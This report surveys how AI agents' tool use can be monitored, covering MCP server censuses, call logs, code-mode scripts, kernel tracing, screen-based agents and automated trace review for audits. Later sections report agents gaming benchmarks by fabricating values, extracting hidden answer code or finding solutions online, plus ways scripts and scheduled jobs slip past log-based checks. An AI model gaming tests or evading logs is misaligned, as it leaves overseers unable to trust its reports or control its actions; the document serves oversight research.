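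The main advantage for a regulator is speed. A server for Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official one, and surveys of regulated firms had not yet detected agent wallets when Stein wrote. A regulator that noticed the server could have asked firms about it early. But the count doesn't measure payment amounts or completed transactions. Signed payment mandates would be much better evidence of both, and Stein suggests looking for traces of AP2 in future work.

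### How packaging changes what an agent does

Productisation, or packaging a capability as a tool, can affect an agent's range of actions in several ways. Calendar tools are a useful example because their history is short. On 5 December 2024, ten days after MCP's launch, a developer published an unofficial server for Google Calendar on GitHub. Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August.

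Packaging can widen an agent's range by making an action easy to add. Before the server existed, an agent could already create an event if it had a browser and the user's password, or if it wrote its own program to contact Google. The server saved such agents work, and it made the action possible for chatbots that had no browser and couldn't run code. The built-in versions then made it available to people who would never install anything from GitHub.

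A packaged tool can also narrow the range of actions by fixing the parameters it accepts. If a calendar tool accepts only a title, a time and a list of guests, the agent can create a meeting but can't delete the calendar or make it public, although a person using the website could do both. An auditor then has far fewer possible actions to consider. Stein similarly contrasts a cryptocurrency transfer tool, which has a clear purpose and clear risks, with a browser, which can fetch a necessary file or malware.

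This protection works only if the company removes or restricts the agent's other ways of taking the same actions. For example, an agent with the narrow calendar tool can still delete the calendar if the company also gives it a browser logged in to the same account.

Packaging actions as tools may also steer agents towards those actions. The calendar tool's description may lead the model to respond to "sort something out with Northfield" by booking a meeting when a short email would do. If many agents had the same few tools, they might all develop the same habit.

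The evidence for steering is thin. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) analysed 5,816 tool calls from workshops where people who maintain scientific databases learned to use agents. A packaged tool for looking up standard scientific terms received 13% of the calls. That is a large share for a specialised tool, but these people normally look up terms in their work, so they may have wanted it done anyway.

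Agents also ignore packaged tools. In one experiment in *CodeCompass* (2026), agents had an MCP tool that described how the parts of a program fit together, and their instructions told them to call it before editing any file. In 51 of 88 trials (58%), they never called it. Rewording and reformatting the instructions increased its use, so tool choice probably depends partly on the prompt and not only on the packaging. Across 180 security test runs in *APEX-Harm* (2026), 87.6% of direct calls went to code execution and only 0.1% to a calendar server.

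To separate these effects, researchers could give the same agent the same scheduling requests with and without the calendar tool, and count the meetings it arranged by any route. If the total stayed the same and only the route changed, the tool would have saved effort without changing behaviour. If the total rose with the tool, it would have widened what the agent did in practice. Researchers can't make this comparison from a census because it contains no record of what agents would have done without the tool.

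### Tools that a public census misses

Companies also build servers for their own systems and never publish them, since they have little reason to share a tool that, for example, approves their own invoices. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that internal MCP servers get more use than public ones, and that business staff are heavy users. If so, Stein's 90% for software may reflect which tools people share more than which ones they use.

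Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), a larger census, has the same gap in coverage. It collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 servers in seven public directories in May 2026. Computing also accounted for most of the tools that Cohere could match to an occupation. We can't calculate a growth rate from the difference in size between the two datasets, because the studies used different sources and Stein excluded projects without a star.

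Cohere, an AI company, applied a much stricter test by asking whether a tool could carry out a whole O\*NET task. Only 2.6% could. Most of the categories it found among the rest were either parts of familiar work, such as one step in maintaining a computer system, or combinations of several tasks. Stein's method assigns a tool to the closest task even if the tool handles only a small part of it. The 18% of tools it places under business and finance are therefore related to that work, but the figure is weak evidence of how much of an accountant's job an agent could do.

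The calendar example may also be weak evidence that public tools foreshadow mass-market products. Calendars were an obvious thing to connect, and Anthropic and OpenAI might have added them on the same dates if nobody had published the GitHub version. Testing the method as an early warning would require counting what share of published tools later appeared in major products.

### Records of what agents called

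Some companies and researchers have logs of actual tool calls. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 calls made through Anthropic's public API, which lets customers' software use Claude. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected every call that 43 developers' coding agents logged over several months.

| | Stein | Anthropic | Zhu and colleagues |
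|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Downloads of public servers | 998,481 tool calls | 432,510 tool calls |
| Period | November 2024 to February 2026 | Late 2025 to early 2026 | September 2025 to June 2026 |
| Whose agents | Anyone who installed a public package | Thousands of Anthropic's customers | 43 users of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex |
| Main result | Software and IT: 90% of downloads | Software: nearly 50% of calls | Running commands was the most common call |
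| Main limit | No record of calls | No way to link calls into sessions | Small group of programmers |

Stein and Anthropic agree that software comes first and that finance, sales and customer service are each much smaller, but they disagree about how far ahead software is. Even Anthropic's figure may overstate the share of agents that do software work, because one programming job can involve hundreds of calls while a restaurant booking may need only a few. The share also varies by product. Stein cites usage data from Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in which computing occupations account for only about 30% of queries.

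The logs from Zhu and colleagues support Stein's finding that general-purpose tools dominate. In these logs, developers' agents used more than 80 different tools, but the top three in each product accounted for over 80% of calls in Claude Code and 95% in Codex. These tools run commands and read or edit files. Because they come with the products, developers can use them without downloading an MCP server, so Stein's data may understate how much agents rely on general-purpose tools.

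Only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is consistent with Stein's 65% figure for action tools, because editing a file counts as an action and is usually easy to undo. The share of action tools is therefore a poor measure of danger.

Claude made these judgements from the context of each call, which can be misleading. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it suspects that many apparent data thefts were security tests. Claude also judged that 73% of calls had a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

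Usage records, unlike lists of tools, can also show how much freedom people give an agent. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. On the API, however, humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to notice.

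The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Stein's census would give the same result for a command-line tool regardless of how long the agent used it.

### Monitoring the whole ecosystem

Stein recommends scanning public tools first, then using interviews, surveys and usage data once a regulator knows what to ask about. This order seems sensible because anyone can collect the public data cheaply and repeatedly. Detailed call records belong to companies such as Anthropic, which choose what to release and can usually see only their own models' traffic. A regulator would learn more from these records but would need the companies' cooperation or a legal power to demand them.

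The method will probably become less informative as general-purpose tools spread. The census records a financial tool if an accountant's agent installs a payments server, but only another browser if the agent pays through a browser. Agents that write their own tools for each job would not appear in the data, and Stein says the method would then stop being useful.

As a remedy, Stein proposes tracking skills, which are written workflows that tell an agent how to combine its tools for a particular job. Developers publish many of these in online registries. A skill for filing tax returns through a browser would show a purpose that the browser tool's name doesn't. But publishing a skill, like downloading a tool, doesn't show that any agent used it.

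## When agents write code or use a screen instead of named tools

The growth of general-purpose tools that Stein measured affects logs as well as censuses. A log of named tools is easy to read because each entry is one action with labelled arguments. But some developers now give an agent one or two broad tools and let it write programs. Other agents click through a screen as a person would. Either kind of agent can send an email without leaving a `send_email` entry in any tool log.

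### Why developers replaced many tools with a few

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model's context window limits how many it can process at once. Most MCP clients put the definition of every available tool into that window before the user's request. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a November 2025 post, gives an example in which the definitions of 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens. Anthropic had seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

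Tool results also fill the model's context window. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published on 4 November 2025, describes an agent that downloads a meeting transcript and attaches it to a record in a sales database. The transcript passes through the model twice, once as the result of the download and again when the model copies it into the next call. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes when copying.

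If the agent writes a program instead, the transcript goes straight from one service to the other. The program runs in an isolated sandbox, and the model receives only what the program returns. The agent can also load only the tool definitions it needs. Anthropic says token use in its example falls by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. It reports a much smaller average reduction of 37% from calling tools through code in its tests on complex research tasks.

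Varda and Pai had proposed the same approach in *Code Mode*, a September 2025 post on the blog of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. They argue that models are better at writing code than at calling tools because they have trained on code from millions of real projects, but on few tool calls, most of them made up for training.

A February 2026 Cloudflare post by Carey, also titled *Code Mode*, applies the idea to the company's whole API, the interface through which other software controls its services. Carey calculates that named tools for the API's more than 2,500 endpoints would take 1.17 million tokens, more than the most advanced models could hold. Cloudflare's new server instead offers two tools that together take about 1,000 tokens.

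The comparison somewhat overstates the new server's advantage. According to Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server*, a copy of the server's documentation, named tools with minimal schemas would take about 244,000 tokens. The new server would still use over 99% fewer tokens, but the named tools' definitions would fit in a large context window.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, offers a test by someone who doesn't sell either approach. Rai, an independent researcher, gave three downloadable models 119 tasks on simulated business services, once with named tools and once in code mode:

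| Model | Tokens per task, named tools | Tokens per task, code mode | Success, named tools | Success, code mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26,602 | 4,362 | 85.7% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16,779 | 5,112 | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 74,608 | 7,553 | 36.1% | 55.5% |

Every model used far fewer tokens, but Gemma's gain in success could be due to chance. The tasks came from only 21 templates, so they tested fewer distinct situations than there were tasks.

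Code mode's success depended heavily on notes Rai wrote by hand about what each tool returns. Without them, Gemma's success rate fell to 66.4% and Nemotron's to 16.0%, well below their results with named tools. A model that writes a program before it sees any results has to know what form they will take, so an inaccurate tool description can do more damage in code mode.

### Cloudflare's search and execute tools

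Both of Cloudflare's tools require a single argument, `code`, which is a string of JavaScript. The description of `execute` is one short sentence about running this code on the company's API, and it doesn't name any particular operation.

The agent first calls `search` with a short program that looks through the API's documentation and returns the few operations the agent needs. It then calls `execute` with a program that uses them. In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from an attack that floods it with traffic. The agent finds the relevant operations and fetches the current protection settings in four tool calls.

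An input schema normally limits what a tool will accept, but the schema for `execute` allows any text. Annotations are also less useful, because `execute` can delete things and an honest developer has to leave it marked as destructive, even though many of its calls only read a list. A client that follows the hint will ask for confirmation every time, and users will probably start approving without reading. DCIChecker, the program that compares descriptions with code, would find few mismatches, since the description accurately covers everything the API can do.

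### One job in two logs

Suppose the company finds that Northfield is in its customer database twice. The user tells the agent to merge the records under accounts@northfield.example and resend invoice 1042. The company also has a rule that agents must never delete a customer record, because its accounts depend on the order history. With named tools, the log might contain these six calls:

| Tool | Arguments | Result |
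|---|---|---|
| `find_customers` | name: Northfield | Records 311 and 874 |
| `get_customer` | id: 311 | 46 orders |
| `get_customer` | id: 874 | 2 orders |
| `update_customer` | id: 311, email: accounts@northfield.example | Updated |
| `delete_customer` | id: 874 | Deleted |
| `send_email` | to: accounts@northfield.example, attachment: invoice-1042.pdf | Email sent |

In code mode, the agent could do the same job with one `execute` call that carries this script:

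```javascript
async () => {
  const to = "accounts@northfield.example";
  const found = await api.request({ method: "GET", path: "/customers?name=Northfield" });
  const records = [];
  for (const c of found) {
    records.push(await api.request({ method: "GET", path: `/customers/${c.id}` }));
  }
  records.sort((a, b) => b.orders - a.orders);
  const [keep, spare] = records;
  const steps = [
    ["PATCH", `/customers/${keep.id}`, { email: to }],
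    ["DELETE", `/customers/${spare.id}`],
    ["POST", "/emails", { to, attachment: "invoice-1042.pdf" }]
  ];
  for (const [method, path, body] of steps) {
    await api.request({ method, path, body });
  }
  return "Northfield records merged, invoice 1042 sent";
}
```

GET reads a record, PATCH changes one, DELETE removes one and POST creates something new, in this case an email. The script makes the same six requests, but the MCP log contains only the call to `execute`, the script and the sentence the script returned.

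| Question | Log of six named calls | Log of one `execute` call |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent call? | Every tool with its arguments | The script, without the number of the deleted record |
| On whose authority? | The token on each call | One token for everything the script did |
| With what effect? | Six results reported by the servers | A sentence that the model wrote before the script ran |
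| Is the record complete and unaltered? | Needs signatures and outside evidence | Needs the same, and evidence of which lines ran |
| Why did the agent do it? | Needs the rest of the trace | The script contains the rule for choosing a record, but the trace is still needed for the rest |

The script is better evidence than the named tool calls of how the agent chose which record to delete. It sorted the two records by number of orders and kept the one with more. With named tools, the model received both records and picked one, perhaps without stating a reason.

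The company's rule is much easier to check in the log of named calls. A gateway can refuse any call to `delete_customer` after reading only the message header. An auditor can search old logs for the same name. Someone still has to list every tool that deletes customers, and they could miss one with a misleading description.

For the `execute` call, the header contains only `execute`, so the gateway has to examine the script. A search for "DELETE" would catch this one, but it would also stop a harmless script that deletes a draft email and miss a script that merges the records through a POST request to `/customers/merge`. The search can also miss a script that assembles the word from pieces or takes it from a service's reply.

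No checking program can decide correctly, for every possible script, whether running it would send a delete request. This follows from the halting problem, a result about the limits of predicting what programs do. A cautious checker could refuse every script it can't prove safe, but it would block many useful ones. A person could review the Northfield script in a minute, but probably couldn't review a thousand like it every day.

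### When scripts can act only through logged functions

Defenders of code mode can answer that a company only has to check what the script tries to do, not the script itself. In the design that Varda and Pai describe, the sandbox has no internet access, and the script can reach outside it only through functions that represent the connected tools. Each call goes to a supervisor, a program outside the sandbox that holds the access tokens and forwards the call to the right MCP server. Even if the code obscures a deletion, the supervisor still receives a call to `delete_customer` and can log or refuse it.

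Anthropic's version, programmatic tool calling, also links each inner call to the script that made it. When the script uses a tool, the developer's program receives an ordinary typed request with an additional `caller` field. For the Northfield deletion, the request would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_05",
  "name": "delete_customer",
  "input": { "id": 874 },
  "caller": {
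    "type": "code_execution_20250825",
    "tool_id": "srvtoolu_01"
  }
}
```

The simple rule works again, and the log has the number of the deleted record. Developers also choose which tools scripts may call. A company could keep `delete_customer` off that list, so the model would have to request it directly and a person could approve the request.

A log with both the script and its inner calls can be better than a log of direct calls, because it shows how the agent selected the calls as well as what it did. An investigator could rerun the script on the saved results, without contacting any real service, to check that it produces the same calls. The script also passes data between services, so the model doesn't have to copy it and has fewer chances to alter an address.

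This answer seems right where the company controls the supervisor and the functions are specific. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* describes two patterns. One gives scripts a typed function for every existing tool, and the other, meant for large APIs, gives them a single general request function. With the general function, the inner record of the deletion would be `DELETE /customers/874`. That is clear enough, but a POST request to an address such as `/batch` would mean little to an auditor who didn't know the API.

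Who has the record of the inner calls also depends on where the script runs. Cloudflare's server runs the code itself, which Carey presents as an advantage because agents need no modification. But the inner calls then take place on the server operator's machines, so the customer's gateway records only `execute`, and the customer needs the operator's logs to find out what the script did. In its documentation, Cloudflare tells developers to enforce permissions and approvals inside the functions that carry out the inner calls. That is the right place for them, but a customer can't confirm from outside that a developer has done so.

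Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, compared the two approaches on ten MCP servers. They found that code execution used far fewer tokens and less time, but concluded that it moves security boundaries from tool schemas into the code the model writes and the feedback it receives when that code runs.

When a script fails, the model receives the error, writes a new script and runs it. If the Northfield script updates record 311 and then fails at the deletion, the next script may update the record again. One job can therefore leave several scripts, some of which ran only partway, and an auditor can't tell how far each one got without a record of the inner calls.

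The host's record also contains less in code mode. With named tools, every result appears in the conversation, but in code mode intermediate results stay in the sandbox by default. Anthropic also suggests replacing personal details with placeholders before anything reaches the model. This protects Northfield's data, but the conversation no longer contains the two customer records that the agent compared. Cloudflare runs each piece of code in a new sandbox and then discards the sandbox, so the results are lost unless the supervisor or a server saved them.

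### What operating-system and network records add

An agent with an ordinary command line doesn't have to use typed functions. Suppose it writes the Northfield script to a file called `tidy.py` and runs it. Four records might help an investigator:

| Record | What it would contain | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's tool log | The command `python tidy.py` | What the program did |
| Operating system | The files and connections the program opened | Which customer records it changed |
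| Network | The destination, time and amount of data | The encrypted contents |
| Customer database's log | The deletion of record 874 and the account used | Whether a person or an agent used the account, and why |

Operating-system records are useful because a program normally can't open a file or a network connection without going through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command can bypass the logs kept by an agent's own software. Kernel records capture the resulting activity, but they contain so many small events with so little context that an ordinary data-analysis script can look the same as a harmful one.

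AgentSight tries to restore the context by also capturing the messages between the agent and its model, after decryption. It links a system event to a message by checking whether the event came from the agent's process or one that the agent started, whether it followed the model's reply within a fraction of a second, and whether it involved a filename, web address or command from that reply. In one test this reduced 521 events to 37. Monitoring added an average of 2.9% to the running time of three programming tasks.

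These links break when an agent arranges for something to happen later. If the agent schedules `tidy.py` to run overnight, the operating system's scheduler starts the program in a process that doesn't descend from the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each exchange with the model a label inside the kernel. The label passes to the processes the agent starts, the files it writes, and any program that later opens those files. In one of two case studies, AgentLoupe traced a scheduled job back to the exchange that had created it.

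AgentLoupe added between 4.5% and 8% to the running time of three tasks, so slowdown isn't the main obstacle. The team hasn't measured how often labels attach to unrelated events or miss related ones. Labels can also spread from file to file until they cover too much to be useful. Two case studies aren't enough to show how serious this would be on a busy company machine.

Both systems require control of the machine where the agent runs. Both also capture the agent's exchanges with the model, so the resulting log is about as sensitive as the host's full conversation.

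### Agents that click and type

Agents can also operate a screen. The program running the agent sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action such as a click at certain coordinates. A log entry for a click at (640, 412) is nearly meaningless without the screenshot, because the button there could have been labeled "Save" or "Delete". To enforce the rule against deleting customers, a checking program would have to interpret the screenshot before every click.

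How much this matters depends on how often agents use the screen when a named tool is available. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could either call a tool or perform a basic screen action at each step. The test used 361 tasks from OSWorld, an existing collection of jobs in ordinary desktop programs, and added 158 MCP tools for seven applications. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, took one tool call or at least four screen actions.

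The researchers judged that a tool would make 250 of the tasks more efficient and that no tool would help with the other 111. They then calculated what they call the tool invocation rate:

```
TIR = (n_t + n_g) / (N_t + N_g)
```

N_t is the number of tasks where a tool would help, and n_t is the number of those that the agent completed with a tool. N_g is the number of tasks where no tool would help, and n_g is the number of those that the agent completed without one. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest rate of any model, at 36.3%.

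The name is misleading because the formula counts only successful tasks. An agent that made the right choice every time but completed half the tasks would score 50%. The published figures allow a more direct comparison, the share of successes in which each model used a tool when one would help. With up to 50 steps per task, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 42.4% of the tasks where a tool would help, and it completed 35.3% using one. It therefore used a tool in about 83% of those successes (35.3 / 42.4). The last column below gives this share for each model.

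| Model | Accuracy, screen only | Accuracy, screen and tools | Tool invocation rate | Successes that used a tool, where one would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 36.3% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 29.5% | 75% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 29.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 21.5% | 79% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 21.0% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 10.9% | 62% |

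Between 14% and 38% of the models' successes involved no tool call, so a tool log would have no entry for them. These figures exclude failed tasks, which an auditor may care about most.

Tools roughly doubled the accuracy of the two models that were worst at using the screen alone. The strongest models gained little. Claude improved by 3.2 points. For comparison, shuffling the order of the tool descriptions changed Gemini's accuracy by 2.2 points in a shorter version of the test. Tasks that needed several tools stayed hard. On those that required four rounds of tool use, Claude completed none with the screen alone and 16.7% with tools.

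OSWorld-MCP also supports the complaint about crowded context windows. By default, the researchers gave the model only the tools for the application in use. When they listed all 158 tools, Gemini's accuracy fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, and it used tools successfully less often. All of these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of which route a current agent would take.

### Whether coding agents need MCP

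Some programmers think agents that can write code don't need the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Tools: Code Is All You Need* (July 2025), Armin Ronacher argues that MCP uses too much context and makes tools hard to combine, because most combinations have to pass through the model. An essay of 28 February 2026, quoted in Conffab's *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI* (2026), claims that MCP has no real-world benefit and points out that models have trained on vast numbers of manuals and scripts for command-line programs.

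The usual example is GitHub, whose MCP server had 93 tools and took up 55,000 tokens by one developer's estimate in August 2025. By October, another developer put the figure at 23,000. GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, offers much the same functions and needs almost no description if the model learned to use it in training. chrlschn.dev's *mcp is dead long live mcp* (2026) accepts this for well-known programs but argues that it doesn't hold for custom ones, which aren't in any model's training data. Tool search and code mode have also eliminated much of the token use that critics complained about.

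Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "lethal trifecta", wrote in 2025 that he had stopped using MCP with coding agents because command-line programs worked better. On 20 September 2026 he still saw almost no reason to use it for a coding agent with unrestricted internet access. But he argued that anyone building something more controlled would want to limit which services the agent can reach, keep passwords and keys away from it, give users a sensible way to connect services, and have "strong audit logging". In his view, MCP makes all of these much easier.

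Others emphasise protecting access credentials. Varda, whom Willison quotes, wants the software around the agent to hold the access token and never reveal it to the model. A command-line program often uses a login stored on the user's machine. An agent that can run such a program can act with all of that user's permissions, and the service may record the agent's actions as the user's own.

Willison's case for MCP is strong for a company that is accountable for what its agents do, but the company could log their actions without the protocol. It could put its own recording program in front of each service or rely on the services' logs. It would then have to interpret a different format for every service, which a common protocol was meant to avoid. MCP doesn't produce a log by itself, though.

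A proposal by the programmer Shrivu Shankar, which Willison endorsed in November 2025, combines the two approaches. The agent writes scripts for most of its work and uses MCP as a secure gateway with a few powerful tools. One of them, `take_sensitive_gated_action`, would handle actions that need special control. In the Northfield job, a script could find and compare the records, but deleting one would require a separate named call, which the gateway could log and refuse.

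## What reading agent logs in bulk has found

A company investigating the Northfield job has only the records that the host, the gateway and the services happened to save. Researchers who evaluate agents have much better records because they choose the tasks, run the agent on machines they control and supply its tools. They can save every message, command and result, even if the agent writes scripts or clicks on a screen. Evaluations are therefore a good way to find out how much an auditor can learn from a nearly complete trace. They also produce far more traces than anyone can read, so several teams now use language models to search them.

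### A shared harness and a shared log format

Most evaluations use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each answer. Many benchmarks have no standard software for running them, so results from different teams are hard to compare. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine benchmarks and nine models. They found that, on only two of the benchmarks, earlier work had tested four or more of the models with the same scaffold (the prompts, tools and control program around a model).

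Their remedy was a shared harness, a program that gives the agent its task, runs it in an isolated environment, saves the log and scores the answer. A developer only needs to supply a function that takes a task and returns a response. The harness records every call to a model or tool and labels it with the task's identifier, so a researcher can retrieve all the calls for one task. MCP's optional trace identifier does a similar job.

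The team ran agents 21,730 times on tasks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, for about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 per run. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per run. The harness recorded costs the same way for every agent, so the team could also compare the agents' costs. On one web benchmark, two agents whose accuracy differed by two percentage points cost $171 and $1,577.

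Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation platform, saves its logs in a structured format. According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), such logs can include the prompts, the model's replies and reasoning, its tool calls and their output, times, token counts, errors and the final score. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a companion program that searches thousands of these logs in parallel. It uses scanners, which Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* defines as functions that take an input from a transcript and return a result. One scanner might look for the words "permission denied", and another might use a language model to judge whether the agent refused the task.

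With a common format, a team can write a scanner once and use it on logs from many models and benchmarks. OpenTelemetry's conventions could make this possible for agents in everyday use, but evaluators have the advantage of also keeping the arguments and results of tool calls.

Logs in a common format can still be misleading. Kapoor and colleagues report that the hosting company Together AI replaced the model behind its DeepSeek R1 service without changing the service's name, so log entries with the same name refer to different models before and after the switch. Some agents also failed silently when they reached a provider's usage limit, and the benchmark scored these failures as wrong answers.

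### What the scores hid

To see how agents got their scores, Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a log-reading program, with GPT-5 as the judge. Their main analysis covered 1,634 traces from three benchmarks. Some successes were guesses or shortcuts. In CORE-Bench, for example, agents are supposed to reproduce published results by running the original code, but one agent ran into errors, edited the script and added made-up values.

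On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the team found eight cases in which an agent came across the correct answer online, either in the benchmark's own dataset or in a research paper. In at least two of these cases, the agent continued without using the answer. A scanner that flagged every visit to the dataset would have counted those cases as cheating.

CAISI (2025), a centre for AI testing within the US standards agency NIST, has three language models review each log and combines their scores. It searched its logs from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, for agents that had solved a puzzle by finding its solution online. It identified three cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the other models. These were too few to affect the overall results much, but the reviewers may have missed some, so CAISI gives the share of such logs as at least 0.3%.

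Logs can also show that a low score understates what a model can do. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined nine models on 71 security tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, for a total of 6,390 runs. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up easily on difficult tasks, stating in about 30% of their messages that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. The instructions told every agent to call a tool on each turn, but two did so less than half the time.

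A pass rate doesn't distinguish any of these from a real lack of skill. Someone using the score to judge whether a model is dangerous could be badly misled, because a user might get past a refusal with a different prompt, and a developer could fix the missing tool calls.

Some failures may be due to the test rather than the agent. In the leaderboard's three benchmarks, between 40% and 56% of failed runs involved an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing software package. Kapoor and colleagues don't know how many of those agents would otherwise have succeeded, because finding out would have required restarting each run from the point of failure with the obstacle removed. On AssistantBench, some agents tried to decline to answer and explained why, but the benchmark scored the explanation as an answer.

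Scores also don't distinguish harmless failures from expensive ones. An agent gets zero whether it declines to book a flight or books it with the wrong credit card. In logs from TAU-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. GPT-5 also completed a purchase with the wrong payment method. A log of tool calls would show a valid booking in each case, so a reader needs the customer's instructions to recognise the mistake.

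These payment examples are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. They all come from one scaffold, which the team later excluded because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark's test set. The team discovered this only by reading the logs, after spending about $1,000 on the runs. The leak was in the benchmark's official code, and an inflated score would not have revealed it.

### One model with three time horizons

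Reading traces can change a headline result by far more than 0.3%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold.

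METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The final answer may be correct either way, so someone has to examine what the agent did. METR then has to decide how to count the run, and it published the results of three choices:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
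|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

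A model's measured success rate depends on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. Four succeed honestly, three fail and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 4/10 = 40% if cheating counts as failure, 7/10 = 70% if it counts as success and 4/7 = 57% if testers discard the cheating runs. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so a few long tasks can move it a lot.

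None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated may have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

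Some of those other results came from OpenAI, which also had to review and approve METR's post under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, published all of their traces, so anyone who disputes a label can check it.

### False alarms in automated review

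Suppose a company has 100,000 traces, of which 100 contain a violation of its rules. It uses a detector that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other traces. The results are:

```
correct flags = 0.95 × 100    = 95
false alarms  = 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998
share of flags that are correct = 95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%
```

More than 95% of the flags are wrong, even though the detector is right about 98% of all traces. Violations are so rare that even a small error rate on clean traces produces far more false alarms than correct flags. If 10,000 of the traces contained violations, the same detector would produce 9,500 correct flags and 1,800 false alarms, so 84% of its flags would be correct.

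This is why good results on common behaviour don't predict good results on rare violations. When human reviewers checked samples of Docent's flags for three kinds of behaviour, they agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of them. But these behaviours were common. On AssistantBench, for example, Docent flagged instruction violations in 67% of failed runs. It would probably do much worse at finding one misused credit card in a thousand bookings. The reviewers also checked only flagged runs, so the figures don't show how much Docent missed.

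The detector in the example is still useful because it reduces the reading from 100,000 traces to 2,093. At ten minutes each, that is about 350 hours of work instead of nearly 17,000. A second detector could reduce the work further. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 90 violations and 40 false alarms would remain, and 69% of the flags would be correct. In practice, two language models are likely to misread some of the same traces, so the improvement would be smaller.

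NIST reports that its reviewing models spotted shortcuts more reliably when they had the intended solution to each task. For a company, the equivalent might be giving the detector the approval rules and the customer's original request.

Scanners need testing before anyone relies on them. Dubois and colleagues describe a scanner for refusals that searched for phrases such as "dangerous" and "sorry". It missed clear refusals that were worded differently, so they replaced it with a language model that sorted each run into one of four categories. At first, the model sometimes tried to continue the agent's task instead of grading it, so they clarified its instructions. They recommend testing the whole scanner again whenever the model behind it changes.

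### What samples and human reviewers can establish

If 2,093 flagged traces are too many to read, the company can read a random sample. Suppose reviewers read 200 and find nine real violations. The share of correct flags is then probably between 2% and 8%, or roughly 50 to 170 violations among all the flagged traces. This estimate is precise enough to decide whether the detector is worth using, but it doesn't identify the remaining violations.

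Estimating how many violations the detector missed is much harder. In the example, five violations remain among 97,907 unflagged traces. If reviewers read 3,000 of these traces and find no violations, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the rate of missed violations is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That still allows for up to about 98 missed violations, so the reviewers can't tell whether the detector caught 95 violations out of 100 or 95 out of 193.

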